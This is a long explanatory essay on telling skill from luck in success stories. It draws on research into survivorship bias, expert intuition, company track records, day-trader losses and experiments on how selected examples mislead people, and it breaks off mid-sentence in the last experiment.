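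However, the finding is about accuracy, and an inaccurate forecast can still lead to a good bet. In the example with invented numbers, about 18% of the products that the gut-follower calls hits become hits. If a hit pays ten times the investment and anything else pays nothing, backing all of these products would return an average of $1.84 for each dollar. The careful forecaster could make the same profit by backing the same products while expecting each one to miss, as venture capitalists do. The gut-follower overestimates the chance of a hit, which can lose money when the payoff is smaller. If a hit paid only four times the investment, the same bets would lose an average of 26 cents on the dollar, and only the careful forecaster would know to refuse them.

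### When the very best are not the most able

Luck and boldness make top performers look more impressive than they are. Denrell and the business researcher Chengwei Liu showed in 2012 that the top performer may not even be more able, on average, than the person in second place. This can happen because success often leads to more success. As Denrell says in the interview, a company that has a great year through luck starts the next one with an advantage.

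Their model simulated a game with five million players, according to The Doctor Will See You Now, a health news site. Each player succeeded or failed in each of 50 rounds. Before the game, every player randomly received a level of skill and a level of dependency, meaning how strongly the result of one round affected the next. With high dependency, a success made another success more likely and a failure made another failure more likely. The players at the very top tended to have high dependency and good early luck, while those just below them were often more skilled.

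In an extreme case, half the players are skilled, with a 60% chance of success in each round, and the other half have a 40% chance. Within each group, half the players play 50 independent rounds, while the other half have their first result repeated for all 50. A perfect score almost always comes from a player whose first result was repeated, because even a skilled player has less than one chance in 100 billion of winning 50 independent rounds. Players whose first result is repeated need to win only once, so 60% of those with perfect scores are skilled, only slightly more than the 50% among all players. Players with 30 successes must have played independent rounds, and 98% of them are skilled.

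The result requires some players to have more dependency between rounds than others. If every player's rounds were independent, a higher score would always be better evidence of skill. Skill must also vary little compared with dependency. If the two groups had a 90% and a 10% chance of success in a round, 90% of the players with perfect scores would be skilled. This is less than the almost 100% among players with 45 successes, but a perfect score would now be good evidence of skill.

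In *When More Selection Is Worse*, Denrell, Liu and Le Mens (2017) found that the distribution of luck also affects whether long-surviving companies are likely to be skilled. They simulated 50 firms, each either skilled or unskilled, whose performance was skill plus luck. Each firm's luck was fixed for life, as when a founder happens to pick a good location. In every period, the worst 10% closed and new firms replaced them. When luck followed a bell curve, the share of skilled firms kept rising. When luck followed a long-tailed distribution, which produces extremely large values much more often, the share rose at first and then fell back towards 50%. In that case, firms that had survived 100 periods were less likely to be skilled than firms that had survived 20.

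This happens because the likelihood ratio changes with performance. In their model, skill adds 1 to performance, and half of new firms have it. A new firm with a given performance is skilled with the following probability.

| Performance | Luck follows a bell curve | Luck is long-tailed |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 82% | 71% |
| 10 | 99.99% | 55% |
| 100 | almost 100% | 50.5% |

When luck is long-tailed, a performance of 100 must have come almost entirely from luck, and a skilled firm is hardly more likely to have been that lucky than an unskilled one. This changes if luck follows a bell curve, because extreme luck is then so improbable that every extra point makes skill more likely. The effect also disappears if firms get fresh luck in every period, because each period is then a separate test and the share of skilled firms rises steadily even when luck is long-tailed.

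Some evidence fits Denrell and Liu's model. Liu analyzed 8,297 acts on the Billboard 100, an American chart of popular songs, from 1980 to 2008. Acts that reached the top 20 had next singles that peaked no higher than about 40 to 45 on average. Acts that had peaked between 22 and 30 had the best prospects for their next single. *A normative theory of luck* also cites a study in which the highest earners had lower average cognitive ability than people who earned somewhat less. Both results are incomplete measures of what makes someone successful, since a next single also depends on fashion and promotion, and people are paid for other abilities besides cognitive ability.

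The second most successful are not always better than the most successful. Liu and Tsay compared academic papers' citation counts with academics' votes on the papers' impact. Among moderately highly cited papers, more citations could go with lower-voted impact, particularly in management. Their model, in which early luck snowballs, produces a similar dip in the middle of the range rather than at the top. So a reader can't discount the most successful and study those just below them without knowing how success builds on itself in that field.

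### Thousands of good decisions

Whether Oprah Winfrey's success is evidence of good judgement therefore depends on whether her career was a series of separate tests or one early piece of luck that led to her later successes. In *Explicit and tacit rationality*, Muehlhauser in effect assumes many separate tests, because he infers her tacit rationality from the "thousands of pretty good decisions" he thinks she must have made.

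Repeated success can be strong evidence of good judgement if each step is a real test. Suppose a career like Winfrey's has six steps, and a person with good judgement has a 50% chance of passing each one, while a person with poor judgement has a 25% chance. The chance of passing all six is 1.6% with good judgement and 0.024% with poor judgement, a likelihood ratio of 64. If one entrant in ten has good judgement, 88% of those who pass all six steps will have it. But if the first success carries people through the other five steps automatically, the ratio is only 2, and only 18% of those who pass will have good judgement. Winfrey had to win over new audiences in Nashville, Baltimore and Chicago, so at least some of her steps were real tests. Later ones, such as launching a magazine when she was already famous, depended more on her earlier success.

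Muehlhauser also mentions business managers he knows who have steady records of good decisions. Those records are weaker evidence if they consist mainly of staying ahead. *Chance Explanations in the Management Sciences* describes a company whose resources are equally likely to rise or fall each period, at random. Over ten periods, the company has an 18% chance of being above its starting point in every period, but only a 6% chance of being above it in exactly half of them. A manager who has a lucky early year may therefore look consistently good for a decade.

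One of the readers who raised survivorship bias gave finance as an example, because it is so large and random that luck alone will make a few people very rich, but said they didn't know how far this applied to Winfrey. Another reader called Muehlhauser's argument circular, because he assumes that good judgement leads to success and then treats success as proof of good judgement. The six-step calculation avoids this circularity only by assuming how much judgement helps at each step. To find out how much it actually helps, someone would have to measure judgement separately from success.

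gwern's reply was that Winfrey's success might even be a sign of poor judgement. Entrepreneurs are known to be over-optimistic, he argued, and start-ups and similar risks lose money on average. Sensible people avoid them, so the few who become billionaires come from the group who were irrational enough to try. A smart, rational child looks at the odds of becoming a musician or talk-show host and decides to be a doctor or an economist instead. Those who look at Winfrey, gwern added, forget the children who wanted to be rap stars or professional quarterbacks and ended up working at McDonald's.

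The careful-and-bold example shows that reckless people can fill the top places, but not that everyone who took the risk was irrational. Suppose ability varies among the bold, as it did among the founders compared with lottery tickets, and 100 able people have an 11% chance of reaching 1,000 while the other 900 have a 1% chance. As before, about 20 succeed, and 11 of these are able. Muehlhauser is then right that the winners have more ability, on average, than the people who tried and failed. The able people average 110, more than twice the careful person's 51, so trying was a good decision for anyone who knew they were in that group. It was a bad decision for the other 900, who average 10. If nobody could tell which group they were in, they should have expected 20, and gwern is right that even the winners made a poor bet.

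gwern's claim that such risks lose money on average is also too broad, since the venture-backed founders whom Hall and Woodward studied came out well ahead on average. Nor does over-optimism among entrepreneurs have to be a character trait. *Chance Explanations in the Management Sciences* describes an argument by the decision researchers Robin Hogarth and Natalia Karelaia. People's estimates of demand for a product contain random errors, and those who happen to underestimate it are unlikely to start a business. The people who do start one will therefore have overestimated demand on average, even if nobody is optimistic by nature. An entrepreneur can be wrong in the way gwern describes and still be as level-headed as anyone else. A really careful one, though, would allow for the fact that an attractive estimate is probably too high.

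Another reader proposed comparing the average result of many rational people with that of many irrational people. They guessed, without claiming to know, that the rational people would be ahead on average but that everyone who was billions ahead would be irrational. A different participant objected that an accurate picture of the world can never reduce a person's chance of winning. Whether that is true depends on whether "winning" means reaching 1,000 or doing well on average. A careful person who becomes bold because they wrongly believe that the odds are good multiplies their chance of reaching 1,000 by 20, but lowers their expected result by more than half. Someone who cares only about reaching the top could also choose the bold course without any false belief.

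Nobody in the thread could say how good Winfrey's odds looked to her when she started, but she had some evidence. While she was still in high school, she won oratory contests and a local radio station hired her to read the news. That made her chances in broadcasting better than those of most people who dreamed of it, and she learned this before she had given up much to pursue it.

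## Telling skilled intuition from luck

Winfrey's speaking prizes and radio job were stronger evidence that she could hold an audience than that she was right to act on her feelings about what to do next. Some people's feelings deserve trust. Experienced nurses can sense that a newborn has a serious infection before blood tests confirm it, and chess masters often see the best move at a glance, but other people feel just as sure when they are only guessing.

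In *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (2009), the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Gary Klein tried to work out how to tell skilled intuition from luck. Klein had spent much of his career studying experts with good intuitions, while Kahneman had spent much of his running experiments in which people's intuitions went wrong. They report that they expected to disagree but mostly agreed. Their sharpest remaining difference was emotional: Kahneman enjoyed seeing overconfident experts proved wrong, and Klein enjoyed hearing about formal procedures that failed.

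### Intuition as recognition

In the 1980s, Klein and his colleagues studied the commanders of firefighting crews, who have no time to list and weigh their options. Most commanders thought of only one option, though the researchers had guessed they would compare two. A commander saw that a fire resembled others he had fought, and a plan came to mind. He imagined carrying it out in the building in front of him. If it seemed to work, he gave the order. If he saw a flaw, he adjusted the plan, and if he couldn't fix it, he moved on to the next one that came to mind. This worked because he had spent more than a decade fighting fires, and imagining and discussing others.

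Chess masters similarly learn to recognize an estimated 50,000 to 100,000 patterns of pieces, which takes about ten years of serious play. A good move then comes to mind without their calculating every possibility. Weaker players often never consider the best move at all.

People with this kind of skill may be unable to explain it. The nurses who noticed infections early could not at first say how they did it. Researchers asked them to go through particular cases in detail and found warning signs, some missing from the medical literature and a few the opposite of those in adults. The researchers then used these signs to train new nurses. So being unable to explain a good hunch, or explaining it in a silly way, is not a reason to dismiss it, as Muehlhauser suspected in Winfrey's case.

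Kahneman and Klein adopt the definition of the psychologist and economist Herbert Simon, who wrote that intuition is "nothing more and nothing less than recognition". A person can therefore have skilled intuitions only if the environment contains cues that are reliably connected with what happens next, and the person has learned to recognize them through long practice with quick, clear feedback.

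The table applies these conditions to five judgements. The last row extends them to a case that Kahneman and Klein do not discuss.

| Judgement | Regular cues | Practice with clear feedback |
|---|---|---|
| Is this burning building about to collapse? | Yes | Yes, after many fires |
| Is this poker bet a good one? | Yes, though they only shift the odds | Yes, over many hands |
| Will this share beat the market over the next few years? | Almost none | Many results, but little to learn from them |
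| What will world politics look like in 20 years? | Almost none | Hardly any |
| Will this start-up become enormous? | Probably weak | A few results, years later |

An environment can be uncertain and still teach skill. Poker players, for example, lose many hands they played well, but they can still learn to play better. Share prices are harder to learn to predict because investors compete to use any sign of where they are heading. If public information showed that a share was about to rise, people would already have bought it and pushed up the price.

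On political forecasting, Kahneman and Klein rely on Philip Tetlock's long study, in which experienced experts predicted distant events no better than untrained newspaper readers. They attribute this to the task rather than to the experts. They point out that the twentieth century would have been very different if the fertilized eggs that became Hitler, Stalin and Mao had been female, but nobody could have worked out how.

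Experience can also teach the wrong lesson. An early twentieth-century physician often had a feeling that certain patients were about to develop typhoid. He checked by feeling their tongues, and many of them fell ill because he went from one patient to the next without washing his hands. He had regular practice and feedback that seemed to confirm his intuition. A founder who gives more money and attention to the employees she has a good feeling about can make the same mistake, because the extra help contributes to their success.

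### Why confidence is a poor guide

As a young psychologist in the Israeli army, Kahneman assessed candidates for officer training. He felt that he got to know each one and could predict how they would do. Reports from the training school showed that the assessments had almost no predictive value, but he felt as certain as before about each new candidate. He called this the *illusion of validity*.

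People have no inner signal that separates a recognized pattern from a guess, since both produce a single answer that feels right. A wrong answer can easily feel right, as in a well-known puzzle where a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together and the bat costs a dollar more than the ball. Nearly everyone first thinks the ball costs 10 cents, but it costs 5. About half of the students at top universities such as MIT and Harvard gave the wrong answer without checking it, as did about 90% at some less selective universities.

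Confidence depends largely on whether the available information is consistent, whether or not it is good. A founder who talked to five friends with the same tastes may feel surer than one who surveyed 500 strangers and got mixed answers. Kahneman and Klein write that people who succeed by chance are likely to develop an illusion of skill. A winner's sincere claim that she "just knew" is therefore poor evidence of skill, since luck alone could have left her just as certain. Her certainty would be evidence only if those who failed had felt less sure beforehand, which her own account cannot show.

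Kahneman and Klein advise looking at the environment and at the person's history of learning it. Both vary from task to task, even for one person. They call this *fractionated expertise* and think it is the norm among professionals. A financial analyst may be good at judging whether a company will sell its products but have no skill at judging whether its shares are cheap. Neither the analyst nor the clients can easily see where the skill stops.

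When cues exist but are weak, a simple formula often uses them better than a person does. Kahneman and Klein cite a review of 136 studies, mostly from medicine and psychology, that compared experts' judgements with mechanical predictions. The mechanical method did better in 63 studies, about equally well in 65, and worse in 8. In another study, 29 clinicians diagnosed patients from personality tests, and a researcher built a formula to imitate each one. On new cases, the formula was almost always more accurate than the clinician. It contained no information that the clinician lacked, but it gave the same answer to the same evidence every time. A person can therefore have hunches based on real information and still use that information inefficiently.

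### Founders and investors who go with their gut

Kahneman and Klein say that many of the successes in popular books about business leaders who followed their gut feelings "owe more to luck than to genius". Their conditions for skilled intuition help show which feelings to trust. Winfrey hosted a talk show day after day in front of people who laughed, cried or looked bored, and then saw the ratings. Few jobs offer better practice in sensing what an audience wants, so her feelings about a guest or a question probably reflected real skill. She had far less practice at big career moves. If "follow your feelings" worked for her on the air, that is little reason to expect it to work for her in real estate, or for a newcomer anywhere.

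Investors in new companies have even less to learn from. An investor who backs ten companies a year, 4% of which become huge, will see about four huge successes in ten years, fewer examples than a chess player can learn from in an afternoon. The final outcomes of several of those successes will still be unknown.

Some evidence supports investors' gut feel. In 2015, Laura Huang and Jone Pearce published *Managing the Unknowable*, a study of angel investors, who put their own money into very young companies. These investors expected to lose their whole stake in most companies and were looking for the rare enormous success. They combined analysis with intuition and followed their intuition when the two conflicted. Their assessments of the entrepreneurs predicted which ventures would be extraordinarily profitable four years later.

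That study measured whether investors could pick out big winners, not whether their portfolios made more money than another method would have. Bold forecasters can name many of the hits in advance and still have larger errors overall. The study's finding seems to conflict with the more recent comparison by Knicker, Bouchaud and Benzaquen, in which investors' real portfolios were no more likely than randomly assembled ones to do extremely well. Both findings can be true if investors can judge people but have little choice over which companies they are offered, or if only some investors have the skill.

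In a 2016 study of gut feelings, Narayanan Kandasamy and colleagues tested how accurately 18 traders on a London trading floor could sense their own heartbeats without taking their pulse. The traders did better than people of similar age in other occupations, and those who did best tended to make more money and to have lasted longer in the business. The researchers inferred that signals from the body help traders succeed. But they did not compare trades made on a feeling with trades made by calculation, and the traders they tested were all still working as traders. To find out whether sensitivity helps traders last or develops with experience, researchers would have to test beginners and follow their careers.

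### What a track record has to show

If it is unclear whether an environment can teach skill, the remaining evidence is the person's results, but a run of successes is not always a test of skill. Someone who has 20 independent hunches a year, each with a one-in-ten chance of coming true, has an 88% chance of being right at least once, and will talk about the one that came true. Like Diaconis's card performer, they never said in advance what would count as a success. A useful record includes every prediction, written down before the result is known.

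The number of people keeping such records matters as well. Margaret's ten heads in a row meant little because there was a 62% chance that at least one of the 1,000 coin-flippers would get them. Among 100 people the chance would have been 9%, and among 10,000 it would have been 99.99%.

The best performer in a crowd may be skilled rather than lucky. Suppose that 1,000 people make ten predictions each, and that 10 of them have real skill and are right 80% of the time, while the other 990 are right half the time. On average, 1.07 of the skilled people and 0.97 of the others will get all ten right. Someone with a perfect record therefore has a 53% chance of being skilled, compared with 1% for a person picked at random. That is enough to justify looking at the person more closely, but not to justify trusting them with one's savings.

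As with Margaret, the test is the next ten predictions. A skilled person has a 68% chance of getting at least eight right, and a guesser has a 5.5% chance. If she gets at least eight right, the probability that she is skilled rises from 53% to 93%. This is why researchers look for *persistence* by picking out the best performers in one period and measuring them in the next.

Small advantages take many decisions to detect. A guesser's success rate typically strays from 50% by about 16 percentage points over ten decisions, 5 points over 100, and 1.6 points over 1,000. Someone who is right 55% of the time would be very hard to tell from a guesser after ten decisions and fairly easy to spot after 1,000. A founder who starts a company every five years makes eight attempts in a forty-year career, so modest skill can hardly ever be detected from a founder's successes alone. The decisions must also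 be independent, for the same reason that a hundred Play 4 prizes from one bet counted as little more than a single win.

### How many admired companies were more than lucky

Companies report their results every year, so they offer a better test than individual founders. Polson and Scott (2012), in *Good, Great, or Lucky?*, used 645,456 annual records of 53,038 companies in 93 countries from 1966 to 2008. They measured success by return on assets, roughly a company's income per dollar of assets.

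Researchers compared each company's result in each year with the result expected of a similar company, given its industry, country, size, debt and market share. They measured the difference in standard deviations and averaged each company's scores over the years. An ordinary company's good and bad years average out to about zero, while a company that is really better than its peers averages above zero. The longer it keeps that up, the harder its results are to explain by luck.

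Polson and Scott tested the 37,014 companies with at least five years of data. Among so many companies, some ordinary ones will have long lucky runs, so they required stronger evidence when few companies appeared exceptional. By this standard, 1,076 companies had a better than 90% probability of being truly different from their peers.

That figure treats each year as a fresh test, although one lucky year can help to bring about the next. Polson and Scott corrected for this by counting fewer years:

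effective years = actual years × (1 − r) ÷ (1 + r)

If the correlation *r* between one year's score and the next is 0.5, a 20-year record counts as 6.7 independent years. Suppose a company has averaged 0.8 standard deviations above its peers for 20 years. If the years were independent, luck would produce such a record in about 6 of 37,014 ordinary companies. If *r* is 0.5, luck would produce it in about 700.

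The correction left 262 companies, 0.7% of those tested. Even this may be too many, since two of the ten clearest cases in the original ranking had done worse than their peers.

Polson and Scott then examined nine popular business books, including *Good to Great*, *Built to Last* and *In Search of Excellence*, which consultants at Deloitte had judged fairly representative. Of the 209 tested companies that the books used as case studies, only 9 had done significantly better than their peers after the correction. The books mentioned only one of the ten clearest cases in the database, the drug company Merck. They missed, among others, the maker of WD-40 and a bulk mailing firm.

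The other 200 companies weren't necessarily lucky. Some appeared in the books as bad examples. The books also used other measures of success, such as share price or sales growth, and a company can be better than its peers without the data proving it. A company with a real advantage of half a standard deviation would usually not stand out after 20 years if those years counted as only 6.7. The books' selection was also better than chance, since 4.3% of their companies passed the test, compared with 0.7% of all companies. But a reader who copies the habits of the 209 is mostly copying companies whose results give no solid evidence that their habits worked.

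Another way to test the books is to see how the companies they praised did afterwards. Five years after *In Search of Excellence* came out in 1982, the investment analyst Michelle Clayman compared its "excellent" companies with a group that had scored worst on the same financial measures. An investment of $100 in the excellent companies at the start of 1981 would have grown to about $182 after five years, while the same investment in the "unexcellent" companies would have grown to about $298.

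*Good to Great* (2001) picked eleven companies whose shares had returned at least three times as much as the market over 15 years. In 2008, Bruce Resnick and Timothy Smunt found that only one of the eleven had kept beating the market by the book's own measure, and none had after they adjusted for risk. That same year, the electronics chain Circuit City, one of the eleven, went bankrupt, and the government took control of another, the mortgage company Fannie Mae.

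However, share returns are a harsh test of management. If everyone already knows that a company is excellent, its shares are expensive, and buyers will earn ordinary returns even if it stays excellent. Clayman's companies were mostly in better financial health than the companies whose shares beat theirs, and the comparison covered only five years in one market. The later returns of the "great" companies are more damaging to the book that praised them, because it had selected them by their share returns. If those earlier returns had come mainly from lasting qualities that the market had failed to notice, more than one company should have sustained them.

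### Traders whose losses are on record

Day traders buy and sell the same shares or contracts within a day. They make hundreds of decisions a year, and stock exchanges record all of them, including those of people who gave up. This makes day trading one of the few areas where researchers can see everyone who tried a strategy.

In *Day trading for a living?*, Chague, De-Losso and Giovannetti followed everyone who began day trading Brazilian stock-index futures between 2013 and 2015 and kept going for at least 300 days. Although these traders had outlasted those who quit early, 97% of them lost money. Only 0.4% earned more than a bank teller, who made $54 a day.

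The most successful Brazilian trader averaged $310 a day, with a standard deviation of $2,560. Over 300 days, luck alone would typically move a trader's daily average by about $148, roughly half of what this trader earned. Among 1,000 traders with an expected profit of zero, about 18 would do as well by chance. Even the best result in the whole group is therefore weak evidence of skill by itself.

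The figures from India are similar and cover far more people. They include everyone who trades futures and options (contracts whose value depends on share prices), not only day traders. In July 2025, India's market regulator, SEBI, reported that nearly 91% of individual traders had lost money in the year to March 2025. A later SEBI study, *Profitability of Individual Traders in the Equity Derivatives Segment (FY25–FY26)* (Patankar and Rath, 2026), put the figure for the following year at 87.7%. The average loser lost 147,000 rupees and the average winner made 122,000. But about 8.75 million individuals traded that year, so roughly a million of them could truthfully say they had made money.

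Patankar and Rath also collected loss rates from other countries. About two-thirds of customers lost money on some leveraged products in Australia and the United States, compared with 74–89% in the European Union. The products and periods differ too much to rank the markets, but in each case most small traders lost money.

Practice doesn't seem to help much. Outlook Money's *The Longer You Trade F&O, The More Likely You Are To Lose* reports on another SEBI study, in which 91% of first-year traders in futures and options ("F&O") lost money, compared with 96.5% of those in their fourth consecutive year. This does not prove that experience makes people worse at trading, because people who stay may differ from those who leave, and they pay more in fees. But Kahneman and Klein would expect this pattern in an environment with plenty of feedback and very few reliable cues.

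### The few who keep winning

In *The Cross-Section of Speculator Skill*, Barber, Lee and colleagues (2014) used every trade on the Taiwan Stock Exchange from 1992 to 2006 to find out whether any winning day traders were skilled. About 450,000 individuals day traded in an average year. Among those who traded more than a small amount, about 20% made a profit after fees.

In one study, researchers ranked traders by their results in one year and measured them in the next, so that luck in the first year would not count as skill. They also included positions still open at the end of the day. Many people sell shares that have risen and keep those that have fallen, so counting only completed trades would hide their losses and make them look skilled. This is survivorship bias within a single person's record.

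The 500 best traders of one year earned 0.61% a day before costs and 0.38% after costs the next year. Traders with a history of losses went on to lose 0.12% a day before costs and 0.29% after. Only about the top 4,000 traders, fewer than 1% of the total, could be relied on to make a profit the following year, or about 1,000 if they paid the highest legal commission.

Another of their tests covers everyone who traded in two consecutive years. About 20% made a profit in each year. If results in the two years were unrelated, 3.9% of traders would have made a profit in both, but 6.6% did. About one in three of those who profited in the first year also profited in the second, compared with about one in six of those who had not. Skill is clearly part of the explanation, but most first-year winners did not repeat their success.

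Indian traders who had made more than a million rupees over the three years to March 2024 had a 48% chance of making a profit over the next two years, according to Outlook Money. The chance was 17% for those who had made less than 100,000 rupees and 4.7% for those who had lost more than a million. A large past profit is much stronger evidence than a small one, but even traders in the most profitable group were slightly more likely to lose money than to profit again.

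Outlook Money also reports that losing is persistent, with 90% to 92% of traders who had lost in two consecutive years losing again in the third. But about 88% to 91% of all traders lose in a typical year, so knowing that a trader lost two years in a row changes the forecast very little.

Winning is more persistent than luck alone would predict. Of the traders who were active in all five years to March 2026, 0.5% (1 in 200) made a profit every year. If every trader had a 10% chance of making a profit each year and the years were independent, only 1 in 100,000 would have done so.

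Steady profits can be misleading if a strategy has rare, enormous losses. Someone who sells options works somewhat like an insurer, collecting small payments in most years and paying out heavily in a few. If a disaster has a 5% chance of striking each year, a seller has a 77% chance of five good years in a row, even if one disaster would cost more than all the profits. TaxGuru (2026), summarizing SEBI's findings, notes that nearly 97% of Indian traders mainly *buy* options. The consistent winners are few enough that they could all be among the remaining 3% or so, although the published figures do not show whether they are.

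Repeated success also does not show what the winners are good at. Barber and colleagues found that Taiwan's best traders earned more around companies' profit announcements, and in small or volatile shares that are hard to value. This suggests they knew something early or reacted to news faster than others. Some may have recognized patterns in prices as a fire commander does in a fire, and some may have had inside information. Ruling out luck therefore leaves several possible explanations, as it did for the Florida lottery's repeat winners.

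Skill does not guarantee a profit either. The 500 most active day traders in Taiwan chose trades that earned 0.14% a day before costs, while occasional traders lost money. After commissions and tax, the 500 lost 0.07% a day, so they would have had more money if they had not traded.

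## How people respond to success stories they know are selected

Researchers can count the traders who lose money because stock exchanges record them. Someone reading about a successful founder has no similar record of founders who failed, but may well know that magazines rarely profile people whose companies closed. If readers allowed for this, selected stories would do little harm. Psychologists and economists have run experiments to test whether they do.

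### Five companies with two founders each

In *Success stories cause false beliefs about success*, Lifchits, Anderson and colleagues (2021) used famous companies that have one founder who finished college and another who dropped out. At Spotify, for example, Martin Lorentzon had graduated and Daniel Ek had not. The researchers recruited 1,650 people on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for pay, and randomly divided them into three groups. One group saw five companies (Facebook, Spotify, Twitter, Uber and WhatsApp), each with the name of a founder who had graduated. Another saw the same companies with founders who had dropped out. The third saw no examples.

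Participants who saw a list also read that not everyone thinks such founders are more likely to build a unicorn, and that plenty of unicorns have founders of the other kind. They then answered comprehension questions. According to Lifchits and colleagues, one question was why these examples were on the list, and the correct answer was that the researchers had picked them because the founders were graduates (or dropouts).

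Each participant then bet on one of two unnamed founders, a graduate and a dropout, and would win $1 if the chosen founder had built a unicorn. The researchers explained that both founders would come from a representative database that left out the companies on the list. They excluded anyone who answered a question wrongly or did not confirm how the bet worked, which left 1,317 people.

| Group | People | Bet on the graduate | At least "fairly confident" in the bet |
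|---|---|---|---|
| Saw five graduates | 451 | 87% | 85% |
| Saw no examples | 460 | 47% | 74% |
| Saw five dropouts | 406 | 32% | 78% |

The groups that saw examples differed by 55 percentage points, although the only real difference between their lists was which founder was named for each company. The researchers could have found five successful graduates whether graduates do better or worse than dropouts, so the likelihood ratio of such a list is 1. Lifchits and colleagues conclude that participants should have ignored the list.

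A magazine that profiles only winners leaves out the failures, but an author making a point about dropouts also leaves out the winners who graduated. Lifchits and colleagues illustrate this with 17 imaginary successes, six of which share a feature. An author who picks five of them, including four with the feature, can make it look typical of success, even though most successes lack it and it is more common among failures. Similarly, a business writer could fill one chapter with founders who followed their gut and another with founders who planned everything.

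Almost all participants gave reasons for their bets, though the researchers had suggested none. Some wrote that a dropout might be a visionary, others that a graduate would know more about running a business. One treated the list as data, writing, "Statistically, the evidence points to college dropouts having more success". Among those who gave a causal explanation, 85% of participants shown graduates explained why a graduate would do better, and 59% of those shown dropouts explained why a dropout would.

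Of the participants who had seen no examples, 66% gave causal explanations, compared with 49% of those who had seen graduates and 32% of those who had seen dropouts. The examples therefore did not make people more inclined to invent explanations. People were also fairly confident without any examples, and seeing them mainly changed which founder they were confident about.

### How far the result can be trusted

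Lifchits and colleagues concede that making people choose between two options may have exaggerated the effect. Participants who saw no examples split almost evenly, so a slight influence could have changed many bets. The confidence ratings suggest that the influence was larger than that. On a scale from −100 (certain of the dropout) to 100 (certain of the graduate), the average was 45 among those who had seen graduates and −21 among those who had seen dropouts.

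The money was a weak incentive, however, because the researchers settled the bets by giving each founder a 1 in 500 chance of success, which made the bonus worth a fifth of a cent on average. The bets are good evidence of what people were inclined to believe, but not of what they would do with their savings. Excluding people after they had seen the lists could also have made the groups less comparable, but Lifchits and colleagues report similar results when they include all 1,650 participants.

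Participants might also have taken the list as a hint about how to bet. In ordinary conversation, people assume that a speaker's examples are relevant and reasonably typical, as the philosopher Paul Grice pointed out. The researchers reply that participants had confirmed these examples were one-sided. At most 3% of any group wrote that they had bet the way they thought the researchers wanted, though others may have done so without reporting it.

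Another objection is that readers treat success stories as fables, not evidence. Someone can find Malcolm Gladwell's chapter about dyslexic entrepreneurs inspiring without concluding that dyslexia helps in business, and Gladwell says they may have succeeded in spite of it. The experiment only partly answers this objection. Seeing five names without any stories still changed participants' bets, but the experiment did not test whether people who read such books for pleasure act on them.

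### Learning only from projects that went ahead

Even a reader who can see every failure may be misled, because people usually have reasons for trying something. Jehiel (2018), in *Investment Strategy and Selection Bias*, modeled investors who each form their own impression of a project. They look up earlier projects that would have given them the same impression and invest if those projects earned more than they cost on average. The record includes failed projects but not the ones that earlier investors turned down. Earlier investors had noticed other things about the projects, so the ones they accepted were better than later investors' impressions alone would suggest.

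Barron, Huck and Jehiel (2023), in *Everyday econometricians*, turned the model into a game. Three ten-sided dice decide the outcome of each project, which costs €1 and pays €3.40 if the dice total at least 22. The investor sees one die before deciding whether to invest. Investing makes money on average if the chance of success is above 1 ÷ 3.40, or about 29%. An investor who sees a 6 needs the other two dice to total at least 16, which happens in 15 of their 100 combinations, so investing loses money on average.

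Suppose that earlier investors each looked at one of the other dice and invested only if it showed 6 or more. They turned down half of the 100 combinations but none of the 15 successes, because two dice can total 16 only if both show at least 6. The record therefore contains 15 successes in 50 projects, or 30%, and an investor who treats that as the true success rate will invest.

| Number the investor sees | True chance of success | Success rate in the record |
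|---|---|---|
| 5 | 10% | 20% |
| 6 | 15% | 30% |
| 7 | 21% | 40% |
| 8 | 28% | 50% |
| 9 | 36% | 60% |
| 10 | 45% | 70% |

A careful investor invests only when the die shows a 9 or a 10. Someone who trusts the record invests on a 6 or higher, which helps create the same misleading record for the next person. Across ten projects, one for each number on the die, the careful investor makes about 75 cents on average, while the trusting investor expects to make €3.50 but loses 7 cents.

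The same problem affects anyone who counts the failures among people who left their jobs on a hunch. Many of those people probably also had savings, contacts or a customer waiting. If so, even a complete list of their results would be too encouraging for a newcomer who has only the hunch.

### Playing the dice game for money

Barron and colleagues had 192 people play this game in groups of three for 20 rounds in a Berlin laboratory. They told participants exactly how the dice determined success, so participants could in principle have worked out the chances and ignored the record of other players' projects. The researchers varied what that record contained.

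| Projects in the record | Share a careful investor accepts | Share accepted by someone who trusts the record | Share participants accepted in the last five rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| All projects, including those turned down | 20% | 20% | 28% |
| Only projects that others accepted after seeing a different die | 20% | 50% | 36% |
| The same, but one of the players is a computer that sees all three dice | 20% | 58% | 42% |
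| Only projects that others accepted after seeing the same die | 20% | 20% | 29% |

Leaving out the rejected projects raised investment by 8 percentage points, about a quarter of the 30-point increase that would have occurred if participants had trusted the record completely. Even when nothing was missing, participants invested more than a careful investor would, perhaps because they enjoyed investing. In another version, people who did not know how the dice decided success invested even more, so knowing this seems to have helped a little.

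The computer made things worse because it invested only in projects that would succeed. Of 100 projects in which the participant sees a 5, it accepts the 10 that succeed. A human player who invests on 6 or more accepts 50 of another 100, and 10 of those succeed. Together, the two players' records contain 20 successes in 60 projects, or 33%, which is enough to make a 5 look worth backing. Jehiel had predicted that good judges make other people's mistakes worse, because the judges' results look attractive to people who lack the judges' information. Participants were misled even though they knew how the computer chose its projects.

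The error disappeared when everyone saw the same die. If earlier investors accepted every project showing a 9, the record contains all of those projects, and their success rate is the true one. So other people's results are a better guide for someone who judges by the same information they used.

To see how individuals differed, Barron and colleagues ran a simpler online experiment with 1,000 people. Participants first made a set of investment decisions, most of them with a record of earlier players' projects. They then made the same choices in two lotteries with stated odds, one using the true chances of success and the other using the chances a person would infer from the record. In the main version, with 202 people, 47% invested exactly as often in the original decisions as in the lottery with the inferred odds, 25% invested more often than that, and 8% fell between the two lotteries.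 Only 3% matched the lottery with the true odds.

Some of this was probably due to poor arithmetic, because people who saw no record also invested too much in this version. The researchers therefore added a version in which a total of 17 was enough for success. People who saw no record then came closer to the true odds, but 79% of those who saw one were still misled to some degree.

### Numbers that are not on the screen

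Even when people know that some cases are missing, they may fail to allow for them, either because they cannot do the calculation or because they never think of the missing cases. Enke (2020), in *What You See Is All There Is*, designed experiments to tell these explanations apart.

A computer drew six numbers, each equally likely to be 50, 70, 90, 110, 130 or 150, and participants were paid according to how well they estimated the average. Each participant saw one number and guessed whether the average was above or below 100. The computer then showed them the other numbers on the same side of 100 as their guess. If there were fewer than three of these, it added some from the other side. Everyone had to answer questions about this rule correctly before starting.

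In one task, participants first saw 130. Those who guessed that the average was above 100 then saw 130, 150 and 70. The two missing numbers had to be below 100, so each was 70 on average, and the best estimate was

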